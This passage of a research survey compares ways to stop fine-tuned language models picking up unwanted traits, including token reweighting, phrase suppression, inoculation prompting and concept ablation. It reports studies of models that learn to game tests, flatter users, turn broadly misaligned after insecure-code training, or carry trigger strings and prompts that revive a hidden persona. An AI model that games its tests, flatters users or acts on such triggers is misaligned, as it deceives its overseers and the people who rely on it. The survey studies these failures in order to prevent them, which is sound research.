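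Token weights that come from the model in training can also reinforce themselves. A token that the model already favours gets a larger weight, which makes it more probable and raises its weight again. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning. DFT lowered the share of maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 64.1 to 53.9 per cent, while the same rule with weights from the frozen copy raised it to 68.6 per cent.

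A second version of PriFT adds up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the correct one, including the correct token itself, and keeps the correct token if the total is at least 0.5. If the three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the second is correct, it scores 0.60 and stays. Wang and colleagues added this version because raw probability favours function words and formatting, which are easy to predict. A developer who wants to keep a dataset's formatting out of the model would object to raw probability for the same reason.

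### Removing the question

In *What Should SFT Learn?*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that a token's probability doesn't indicate whether it is worth learning. An improbable token may be a quirk of the writer or the step that the example is meant to teach. Their method, CIG-SFT (CIG stands for conditional information gain), measures how much the task helps to predict each token.

A frozen copy of the original model reads each training answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Let p₀ be the probability of a token with the question and p₀⁻ its probability without it. The preceding part of the answer is the same both times. The token's score is

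c = (log p₀ − log p₀⁻) / (−log p₀⁻),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the question didn't make the token more likely, and a score near 1 means that the question almost fully explains it. The weight also depends on p, the token's current probability in the model being trained:

w = p(e^(c/λ) − 1) / [1 + p(e^(c/λ) − 1)].

Gu and colleagues derive this formula by rewarding the model for the token while penalising it for moving away from its current predictions. The constant λ, which they set to 0.3, controls the strength of the penalty.

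Suppose a training answer solves the problem about Natalia's clips. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are those at the start of training, when p = p₀.

| Token | With the question | Without it | DFT weight | c | CIG-SFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48", the April sales | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| "half", in an unusual first step | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
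| "is" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| "Behold", a flourish | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

DFT gives "half" and "Behold" the same weight because they are equally improbable. CIG-SFT distinguishes them because only "half" becomes more likely when the model is given the question. It also ignores "is", which the model can predict from the sentence so far.

Gu and colleagues trained two maths models on 30,000 worked solutions and a coding model on 10,000 examples. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over 16 attempts. Where they tested both versions of PriFT, it gives the better one.

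| Training | Maths, 1.5 billion parameters | Maths, 7 billion | Code, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 17.2 | 30.9 |
| SFT | 13.8 | 19.7 | 32.8 |
| DFT | 26.3 | 31.7 | 34.2 |
| PriFT | 30.3 | 36.4 | 33.6 |
| CIG-SFT | 31.5 | 38.5 | 35.4 |

CIG-SFT clearly beats DFT in maths. Over five runs of the smallest model, it averaged 31.0 per cent, compared with 26.4 for DFT and 29.5 for PriFT. When Gu and colleagues removed the score c from the formula, accuracy fell to 21.9 per cent, so the method's accuracy depends mainly on the comparison with and without the question. The lead over PriFT is small, and on code all the methods perform similarly. Scoring the tokens added about half an hour to the 1.6 hours of training.

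These experiments measured accuracy, not stylistic habits. The closest evidence on style comes from two worked examples of the weights. In one, "substitute" and "check" got high weights, while "boxed", part of the usual formatting for a final answer, got a weight near 1 from DFT and 0 from CIG-SFT. It is unknown whether a model trained this way uses the formatting less.

### Adjusting a finished fine-tune

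None of these weights is negative, so they can weaken the push towards a token but can't turn it into a push away. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, by Li, He and colleagues (2026), makes this point and proposes a correction after training, called SCALE. It starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary SFT with LoRA. At each weight matrix W, the fine-tune has added a change ΔW, and SCALE computes

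Wh + λΔWh,

where h is the matrix's input and λ is now a gate that varies from token to token. A gate of 1 keeps the fine-tune as it is and 0 switches it off. A value between them weakens its effect, a negative value reverses it and a value above 1 exaggerates it.

A small linear function of h sets each gate. To train these functions, Li and colleagues freeze everything else and minimise the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when most of the probability is on one token. They show why this might help in a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer. Lowering the entropy strengthens the helpful changes and weakens the harmful ones if the model already gives the right answer a higher probability, but does the opposite if the wrong answer has the higher probability.

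On five maths benchmarks, SCALE raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.5 per cent after ordinary LoRA training to 37.8 per cent, compared with 32.8 for DFT. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 21.9 to 43.6, compared with 37.5 for DFT. But Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the gates and reported the best-scoring one on the test benchmarks, which favours SCALE. They repeated the 1.5B experiment three times with a fixed range and again averaged 37.8 per cent. That rules out a lucky run, but the fixed range was the one that had scored best on the same benchmarks.

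In the 1.5B maths model, 39 per cent of the gates were negative and 43 per cent were above 1. Restricting them to values between 0 and 1 when the model answered cut its accuracy from 37.1 to 19.4 per cent. In one coding model, however, preventing negative gate values improved the score by 2.8 points.

Li and colleagues did not test SCALE on style, and its design gives little reason to expect it to remove a learned style. Each gate scales everything that the fine-tune changed in one matrix, so it can't undo a habit and keep a skill if both depend on the same change. Low entropy is also a poor sign that a style is absent, because a model that always answers in capitals can be very confident about the next capital letter.

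### Removing overused phrases

Some habits are phrases that a developer can list. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compiles such a list by comparing a model's stories with human writing. Gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, and the words "heart hammered ribs", ignoring small words in between, about 1,200 times as often.

Their first tool, the Antislop sampler, works while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Waiting for the whole phrase avoids the main problem with banning single tokens. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. The sampler can also let a phrase through when there is no good alternative, so an essay on tapestries can still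 include the word "tapestry". At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase, but it slowed generation by 69 per cent with 1,000 patterns and by 96 per cent with 8,000.

The second tool trains the habit out of the model. Each training example stops just before an unwanted phrase. For example, a story might stop after "Princess", where the model would have continued with "Elara". Training raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", above that of "Elara". The loss lets these scores move but keeps those of all other tokens close to their original values, and it stops pushing an alternative further ahead of "Elara" once the gap is large enough. Paech and colleagues call this method final token preference optimization (FTPO) and compared it with DPO on the same examples.

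| Gemma-3-12b | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Language models judged both kinds of writing. FTPO did much less harm than DPO, though suppressing 2,000 patterns lowered the model's MMLU score from 59.0 to 55.9 per cent. FTPO also removed only 66 per cent of the patterns from Llama-3.3-70B, because Paech and colleagues had to train only that model's output layer to prevent repetitive writing.

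A model that stops using one phrase may start overusing another. FTPO encourages particular replacements, so "Nadia" could become the new "Elara". Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which models replaced banned words with slightly misspelled versions or related forms, but they didn't check their own models for newly overused phrases. The variety of words stayed stable after training, which makes a switch to a few replacements less likely. Repeating their comparison with human writing on the trained models would test this more directly.

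### "Not X but Y"

A sentence pattern is harder to list than a phrase. One well-known pattern rejects a plain description in favour of a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tried to train this pattern out of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Italian. DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers raised its rate from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. SFT on 797 plain answers cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7, well below the roughly 12 to 14 in Boggia's human texts.

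Boggia ran SFT with LoRA, so the resulting change could be applied at partial strength, much like a single SCALE gate for the whole model. The table shows the pattern's rate per 10,000 words in a second test.

| Strength | Speeches | Promotional text | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

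At a quarter of full strength, the correction made promotional text worse. No single strength suited all three genres, because one that brought arguments close to the human rate removed the pattern from speeches entirely. Each figure comes from only two prompts with six answers each, so the exact values are uncertain. Boggia inspected the answers informally but did not measure whether their meaning had changed or whether another figure of speech had replaced the pattern. Boggia also warns that a model can easily paraphrase to get around a penalty on the words that usually begin the pattern, such as "not just".

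Even the human count used as a target is uncertain. In hand-checked Italian passages, 82 per cent of the matches in model-written text were genuine corrections, compared with only 17 per cent in human text. The rest were mostly ordinary contrasts. A model adjusted to match the human count could therefore still use genuine corrections more often than people do.

As with "frog" in OpenAI's training data, a count alone doesn't show which uses are bad. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites Druck and colleagues' study of web articles, in which GPT-6 Astra used corrective framing about 12 times as often as human writers. It also points out that useful and gratuitous contrasts of this kind can share the same trigger words. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the same tic in Mandarin, therefore examines whether each use suits its context, which a list of banned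 patterns can't do.

### Styles that fill every token

A program can find and remove a phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper". It can't remove the style of the maths answers in Spanish capitals this way, because the same tokens carry the style and the content. For example, "CLIPS" is the correct word for what Natalia sold and is also in capitals, and a weight applies to the whole token. If the original model gave "CLIPS" a probability of 0.40 with the question and 0.01 without it, CIG-SFT would give it a weight of 0.84, and training would reinforce the capitals along with the correct word.

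Probability-based rules such as DFT and ProFit would discount the opening of such an answer and then train on most of the rest. Spanish capitals are very unlikely after an English question, but by the tenth word they are likely to continue. This might still limit the habit, since the model would get little training in starting an answer in Spanish capitals. But it would learn the arithmetic mainly as a continuation of Spanish capitals, and the chess puzzle results suggest that a hard skill may not transfer fully to another style. Nobody has yet tested these rules on such data.

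Tone is also spread across many tokens. A formal writer chooses "obtain" over "get" and "however" over "but", and a model may assign each choice a fairly high probability, so no threshold would catch them. The order of an argument may not affect the wording at all. Training answers that all state their conclusion first could use the same sentences as answers that state it last. The conclusion's tokens depend heavily on the question, so CIG-SFT would tend to give them high weights wherever they appeared.

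Token weights don't address triggers either. They change how strongly a model learns to write code after formally worded questions, but not whether the formal wording or the request itself triggers the code.

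## Does asking for the unwanted trait during training keep it out afterwards?

Changing the training prompts can separate the Spanish from the capitals in a word that has both, which token weights can't do. In October 2025, two groups independently proposed training with prompts that include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. Both called the method inoculation prompting.

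### Asking for Spanish to get English

Suppose a trainer has maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and wants the model to learn only the capitals. Tan and colleagues put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before each problem and leave the problems and solutions unchanged. They fine-tune as usual, then test the model without the added prompt. To teach the Spanish but not the capitals, they use "You always capitalize your responses." instead.

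One training solution begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ". Under an ordinary prompt, the untrained model would write something like "Natalia sold", so training has to teach it to use both Spanish and capitals. When the prompt asks for Spanish, the model would probably write "Natalia vendió" already, so training mostly has to teach it the capitals.

On the unrelated UltraChat prompts, GPT-4.1 inoculated against Spanish almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the model was inoculated against capitals instead, it never used them but still answered in Spanish. The model inoculated against Spanish also used capitals less than the naive fine-tune did, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

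They also tried the method on the mixed Spanish and French data, which had taught the naive fine-tune to use both languages. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model never answered in Spanish and reliably used French. Inoculating the French half had the opposite effect. Deleting the unwanted half would be simpler here, so the method is more useful for traits that occur together in the same examples.

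The table shows the percentage of answers that had one trait without the other in the smaller replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns are for the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and the last two are for the same prompt with an added request to be concise.

| Model | English capitals | Lower-case Spanish | English capitals, concise | Lower-case Spanish, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
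| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive fine-tune | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Inoculated against Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
| Inoculated against capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

Tan and colleagues say that Qwen, unlike GPT-4.1, kept writing in capitals. Their claim fits the concise answers better than the others. Under the plainer prompt, only 35 per cent of answers were in capitalised English, and the rates don't show whether the other answers had both traits or neither.

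### Cheating, flattery and restaurant reviews

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method with several prompts on each of four datasets that teach a skill along with a bad habit. The last column of the table gives the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the habit before training and how well it prevented the habit afterwards.

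| Training data | Model | Unwanted habit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Mixtral Instruct | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong solution | 0.57 |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Qwen2-7B base | Toxic language | 0.69 |

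Wichers and colleagues also ran the Python experiment on Qwen2-7B base, training it only on solutions that cheated by returning a fixed value. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training. They think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating solutions. None of the prompts had made this model cheat before training, so their rule for choosing a prompt would not have helped.

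The restaurant reviews contain a classic spurious correlation. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. With the best wording, telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

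Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the sycophancy experiment, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Prompts that asked the model to praise the user mostly failed to stop it agreeing with wrong solutions, but they did reduce the praise, which is the more stylistic of the two habits.

### Does lower surprise explain the effect?

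Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The earlier toy model illustrates how large this effect could be. In that model, a general habit supplied half of the shift in a style token's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, which raised the probability to 0.5 on unrelated prompts.

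Now suppose that an inoculation prompt raises the token's probability to 0.9 before training starts. Training then has to raise the log-odds by only 0.75 to reach a probability of 0.95, compared with 5.9 without the prompt. If half of that increase again comes from the general habit, the token's probability on unrelated prompts rises only from 0.05 to 0.07.

Tan and colleagues tracked what Qwen was learning by asking it ten questions with one-word answers during training. When asked for the common name of H2O, for example, the model could show only the capitals by answering "WATER" or only the Spanish by answering "Agua". When they inoculated Spanish, the probability of the English answers in capitals quickly approached 1, while that of the lower-case Spanish answers soon levelled off. Inoculating the capitals reversed the pattern. These probabilities show that the model learned the trait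 that wasn't inoculated and largely didn't learn the other, but they don't measure surprise.

Placebo prompts test more directly whether the meaning of the instruction matters. For models trained on insecure code, both the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." and a description of code with subtle errors prevented most emergent misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the description but no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string. But prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil, which the idea of surprise doesn't obviously predict.

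A test on subliminal learning fits the idea less well. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10 per cent of the time before training and 25 per cent after training on number lists from an owl-loving teacher. Telling the model during training that it loved owls prevented the increase. Telling it that it hated owls also worked, but telling it that it loved birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more prominence to the word "owl", so a prompt had to contain that word to be effective.

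They also taught Qwen new associations by training it to answer in capitals under "You are Alice.", in Spanish under "You are Bob." and normally under "You are a helpful assistant." Then they trained the model on Spanish answers in capitals under one of the two names. If expectation is what matters, Bob's name should work like a request for Spanish and Alice's like a request for capitals. Bob's name worked about as well as the explicit request, but Alice's had a weaker effect, with the average log-probability of lower-case Spanish answers levelling off at around −5, a probability of less than 1 per cent. The earlier experiment in which Alice spoke German worked as expected, so a learned association can inoculate a model but doesn't do so reliably.

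Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the mechanism by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" persona. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss on these answers, as the surprise explanation requires. They also measured how far the gradient pushed the model's activations towards the persona vector for evil. The average cosine between the two was 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with inoculation prompts, so inoculation removed most of the push in that direction. But inoculation still worked when they deleted this part of the gradient, so the weaker push can't be the whole explanation.

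Inoculation is much less effective against a habit the model already has. Grant and colleagues first gave models the evil persona and then continued training on the same kind of data. For a model with a moderate form of the persona, single inoculation prompts lowered its score from 34.3 to about 26 out of 100. For a strongly affected model, choosing at random from three prompts made almost no difference. If OLMo 3 learned its heavy use of bold type before SFT, as Rosser and Lee suspect, inoculation during SFT would probably not remove it.

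### When the prompt captures every trait

An inoculation prompt appears in every training example but not in the test, so the model may learn to show everything it was taught only when the prompt is present. Researchers call this conditionalization. It could make inoculation look more selective than it is, and could also suppress the trait the trainer wants. The goblins Zhao and colleagues planted showed this effect under some training prompts.

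The toy model can include this effect if it has a third number for a habit tied to the training prompt, alongside those for the general habit and the habit tied to maths. All three grow at the same rate, so the general habit now supplies a third of the shift instead of half. A trait that the prompt doesn't mention reaches a probability of 27 per cent on unrelated prompts, compared with 50 per cent before. The wanted capitals would become less likely in this way even if the added prompt were irrelevant, such as a remark about the weather.

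In February 2026, researchers who had replicated seven setups from the two original papers reported signs of this in most of them. They compared ordinary inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They also tried thousands of rephrased inoculation prompts, so that the wording varied across the data. The table gives their own rating of the evidence for each effect.

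| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Inoculation also suppresses the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Gaming a stated criterion | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
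| Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Part of the effect appeared without any inoculation. When tested under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt were significantly less misaligned than those trained under the test prompt. Someone who compared an inoculated model with a baseline trained under the test prompt could mistake this difference for a benefit of inoculation.

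In two pairs of styles, one of them French and capitals, a single inoculation prompt almost eliminated the wanted trait. Rephrasing the prompt brought that trait back while the unwanted one stayed low, but in most other setups the unwanted trait came back too. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection against emergent misalignment entirely. The researchers suggest that inoculation works by quickly tying the unwanted trait to the prompt, before the model needs to learn a general version of it, and that varied wording may slow this down.

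They also objected that some of the published prompts describe everything the data teach. A prompt that asks for harmful medical advice, for example, leaves a model trained on such advice with almost nothing to learn. The unwanted trait then stays low because training has little effect of any kind.

The replications used one training run per result and fairly weak models. The researchers don't claim that conditionalization explains the whole effect, and they could not say how much it explains, but they think that inoculation, when it works well, mostly affects the unwanted trait. The toy results support this view. Spanish and capitals share the same training prompt, so a change of context alone should have suppressed both about equally. The weakened capitals in GPT-4.1 are consistent with a partial effect of context.

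Grant and colleagues also found that an arbitrary prompt is generally not enough to keep a trait out. Random sentences left 97 per cent of the evil trait in place and neutral instructions left 95 per cent. Prompts asking for flattery left 66 per cent on average, though individual prompts varied widely. But they used the same system prompt in training and testing. When they changed it, most of the evil behaviour that had survived inoculation disappeared, and the trait also weakened in several models trained with unrelated prompts. Grant and colleagues think this is why their results differ from the February ones.

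Grant and colleagues also confirmed the trade-off over wording. Averaged over nine single prompts, inoculation lowered a sycophancy score from 94.1 to 5.6, but choosing at random among three prompts lowered it only to 41.1. In another test, every evil answer was also in capitals, and the model was meant to keep only the capitals. Three prompts reduced the evil score from 91.9 to 31.5 and the use of capitals from 99.4 to 54.8 per cent. A single prompt nearly eliminated the evil persona but also stopped the model from learning the capitals. This side effect was stronger than it would be in ordinary supervised fine-tuning because they computed the loss on the prompts as well as the answers.

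### Inoculating only the affected examples

If some examples lack the unwanted trait, the trainer can omit the instruction from them, as Tan and colleagues did with the French half of their mixed data. A later experiment tested this selective inoculation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using data in which every answer had a wanted trait (capitals or cited sources) and half also had an unwanted one (malice, flattery or invented facts).

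Instructing the model to be malicious and evil in only the bad half of the training examples suppressed the bad traits about as well as doing so in all of them, and the model kept more of its capitals. For cited sources, it made almost no difference which examples had the instruction. Instructing only the bad half had an advantage, however, because the clean half then used the same system prompt as the test. The researchers therefore repeated one case with a remark about bananas in place of the instruction. This also seemed to suppress malice, but the effect weakened when they tested with another neutral prompt. The real instruction still worked under that prompt, though the model lost some of its capitals. The researchers ran each version only once.

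Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, dealt with a harder case in which only 5 per cent of the examples are clean. They argue that uniform inoculation never shows the model the wanted trait without the instruction, so the data don't settle when either trait should appear. Their remedy, stratified inoculation, has three steps:

1. Pick out the examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait.
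2. Give these examples varied prompts that don't ask for it, and give all the others the inoculation prompt.
3. Repeat the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training data.

In one of their six setups, the model was meant to learn French without capitals from 5,000 examples, 250 of them distinct clean ones. The clean examples had four kinds of prompt: neutral prompts, unrelated facts (for instance about snow leopards), requests for lower case, and prompts that quoted the inoculation prompt and told the model to disobey it. The table shows average scores out of 100 over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column averages over six kinds of test prompt that don't ask for capitals, including some that share words or structure with the inoculation prompt.

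| Training | French | Capitals, standard prompt | Capitals, six kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4.9 | – |
| Naive fine-tune | 32.0 | 83.0 | – |
| Uniform inoculation | 52.9 | 11.5 | 31.1 |
| Stratified inoculation | 71.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| The 250 clean examples only | 63.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 clean examples | 67.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

Uniform inoculation appeared to nearly solve the problem under the standard prompt, but not across the wider set of prompts, where stratified inoculation came much closer. Training on only the 250 clean French answers and discarding the other 95 per cent of the data worked almost as well as stratified inoculation. Keeping the rest of the data raised the French score by about seven points but also slightly increased stray capitals.

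The benefit was much larger for traits that take more examples to learn. When the wanted trait was historical background in sports advice, training on the clean examples alone gave a score of 40.0, while stratified inoculation gave 83.0. For technical terms in financial advice, the scores were 34.2 and 80.1. Training for longer on the small clean set taught more of the wanted trait, but in some setups it made many answers unreadable.

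Uniform inoculation worked better on surface styles than on harmful advice. It lowered the score for poetic style from 67.4 to 16.4, but the score for dangerous medical advice only from 94.7 to 73.3. Stratified inoculation lowered the same scores to 11.4 and 22.9. Models readily write in capitals or verse when asked, but they tend to refuse requests for harm. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which replaces the prompt with a removable set of weights, found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits before training.

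Varied prompts and repetition both helped. Repeating the clean examples but keeping the inoculation prompt on all of them reduced the unwanted traits less than stratified inoculation did. Giving the clean examples one neutral prompt worked worse than giving them varied prompts, and for poetic style it worked worse than uniform inoculation. Stratified inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait. The score for technical terms was 7.8 points lower than under uniform inoculation.

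Sorting an answer with the unwanted trait into the clean set does more harm than the reverse. If a few answers in capitals are left in the clean set, the model is trained on capitals under ordinary prompts and starts using them more. Giving clean answers the inoculation prompt changes little, so it is safer to inoculate every doubtful example. Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced these errors at random, whereas a real classifier might keep missing the same subtle form of a trait.

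### Writing a prompt for an unknown trait

All these methods require the trainer to name the unwanted trait or at least show an example of it. In the May 2026 experiments on lost maths ability, the researchers put ten of the teacher's answers in the prompt instead of describing the teacher's style, with mixed success.

The researchers who tested selective inoculation also tried to generate the instruction automatically. In one version, GPT-4.1-mini read the dataset with a short description of the wanted trait, flagged suspicious examples and wrote a prompt from them. The other version used a sparse autoencoder:

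1. It compared the training answers with the model's own answers to the same questions and took the 200 dictionary entries whose activity rose most.
2. A language model described each entry and judged whether the wanted trait or harmless assistant behaviour explained the rise.
3. The language model then turned the unexplained entries into a single inoculation prompt.
4. An example received this prompt if at least three of its ten most changed entries were unexplained.

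The resulting prompts suppressed the bad trait in the data about as well as a handwritten prompt did. They sometimes failed to stop related traits that the data didn't contain, such as the flattery that appeared after training on malice. The same prompts also had some effect on Llama and Gemma models. The autoencoder version takes a lot of compute because it passes the whole dataset through the model three times.

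This procedure would need changes to handle style. The second step sets aside "general formatting patterns" and other quirks of language as harmless, so headings or a stock phrase would probably never be named in the prompt. A trainer could instead ask for every change that the skill doesn't explain, but would then have a longer list to check.

Tan and colleagues showed that a prompt can sometimes work without naming the exact feature. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure programs whose requests contained a special string and 6,000 secure programs whose requests did not. The string became a trigger for misalignment. Adding a training instruction to be evil only when the request contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. A prompt that mentioned no trigger was much less effective. The trainer still had to suspect that a trigger existed. Formal vocabulary would also be much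 harder to describe as unusual.

### What later prompts bring back

An inoculated model can usually still show the unwanted trait under the right prompt. This is partly desirable when the trait is a style, since a user who asks for capitals should get them. After stratified inoculation, the French model scored 90.6 for capitals under the exact inoculation prompt but only 14.0 under other explicit requests for capitals, so a trainer should also check that the model still follows differently worded requests.

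A bigger problem is that the trait can return when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models trained on insecure code with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar models with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The title of Tan and colleagues' first version used the word "suppress" for what inoculation can do to traits, which the conference version changed to "reduce trait expression".

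In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a small part of the data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question asked for a particular answer format. When asked for that format, the naive model, trained without an inoculation prompt, gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers inoculated ten models by training them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the rate was nearly 100 per cent, far above the naive model's. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0 to 90 per cent, depending on the training run. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona in some models.

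Having the model write its own training answers under the inoculation prompt can help. After training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under prompts that resembled or contradicted the inoculation prompt. Under the inoculation prompt itself, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's answers. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

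Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts bring a trait back. They inoculated Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against capitals, using training answers in capitals and in languages other than English. They then tried prompts that asked for capitals, forbade them or merely suggested an announcement. For each test prompt t, they computed

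a(t) = the average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h is the activation just before the answer begins and μ is its average over the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this score and the use of capitals was 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger one. The similarity in meaning between each test prompt and the inoculation prompt did worse than nothing, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.19. This is probably because a prompt that forbids capitals looks much like one that demands them.

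For emergent misalignment, the activation score also did better than text similarity, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 against 0.67 and 0.51. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation in each case, which may have inflated these figures. They also did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour. A trainer could still use the score to decide which of many candidate prompts to test first.

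Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to weaken the inoculation prompt as a trigger by pairing it with some clean answers. Replacing up to half of the unwanted answers with clean ones reduced the trait under that prompt roughly in proportion. They also made the instruction depend on a password (the rare word "dziew" in an earlier version of the work), which an operator could delete from users' messages. The trait was much weaker when the password was missing or wrong, but in some setups the correct password brought part of it back even under a neutral prompt.

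A trainer can also replace the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train such a token to stand for the unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then use the token for inoculation and remove it before release. This worked for cheating on tasks but failed for sycophancy and harassment. They conclude that the model still has the behaviour, but that triggering it takes an input users can't enter.

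Ordinary words related to the training cue can also bring out the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a learned token that stood for a kind of quarantine, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Without any cue, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on questions like those in training. Mentioning a simulation in the prompt raised it to 0.43, and mentioning quarantine raised it to 0.51.

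## Can the feature be blocked inside the model during training?

An inoculation prompt changes what the model learns by changing the activations it computes during training. A trainer can also alter those activations, or the gradients, directly. The trainer then doesn't need a prompt that brings out the trait, and the model has no training prompt to associate the trait with. Most of these methods still require the trainer to name the trait. One method, GRASP, instead takes its target from the weights of a model that has already learned the trait.

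### Removing a direction from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, treats a concept as a direction in the space of activations and removes that direction while the model trains. Let q be a vector of length 1 along the direction and h the activation at a chosen layer. During training, the model replaces h with

h − (q · h)q.

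For example, if h is (3, 4) and q is (1, 0), the model continues with (0, 4). Later layers can't use the direction q to predict the training answers, so strengthening it there wouldn't reduce the training loss. The trainer switches the subtraction off when training ends.

*Inoculation Adapters* describes how to find the directions. The trainer first compares the activations of the original model with those of a fine-tuned one. The trainer then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the differences vary most, or a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into dictionary entries. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate each direction most strongly and decides which directions represent the unwanted concept. The trainer doesn't need labelled examples but must be able to recognise the concept.

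For models trained on insecure code, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list misalignment rates of 0.5 per cent for CAFT with principal components and 2.4 per cent with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 4.0 per cent for their own naive fine-tune. The naive model wrote vulnerable code, the intended skill, on 93.9 per cent of test prompts, while the two CAFT models did so on 84.8 and 87.3 per cent. One possible reason for the loss is that the original model already used the removed direction for the task. For instance, a model that can't represent malicious intent might be worse at writing exploitable code.

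Removing a direction at one layer may not be enough to block a feature. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* subtracted a direction at the middle layer while training models for narrow purposes, so training could still change the other layers. This somewhat weakened the traces of the training data in the models' activations, but much of the bias remained in every model.

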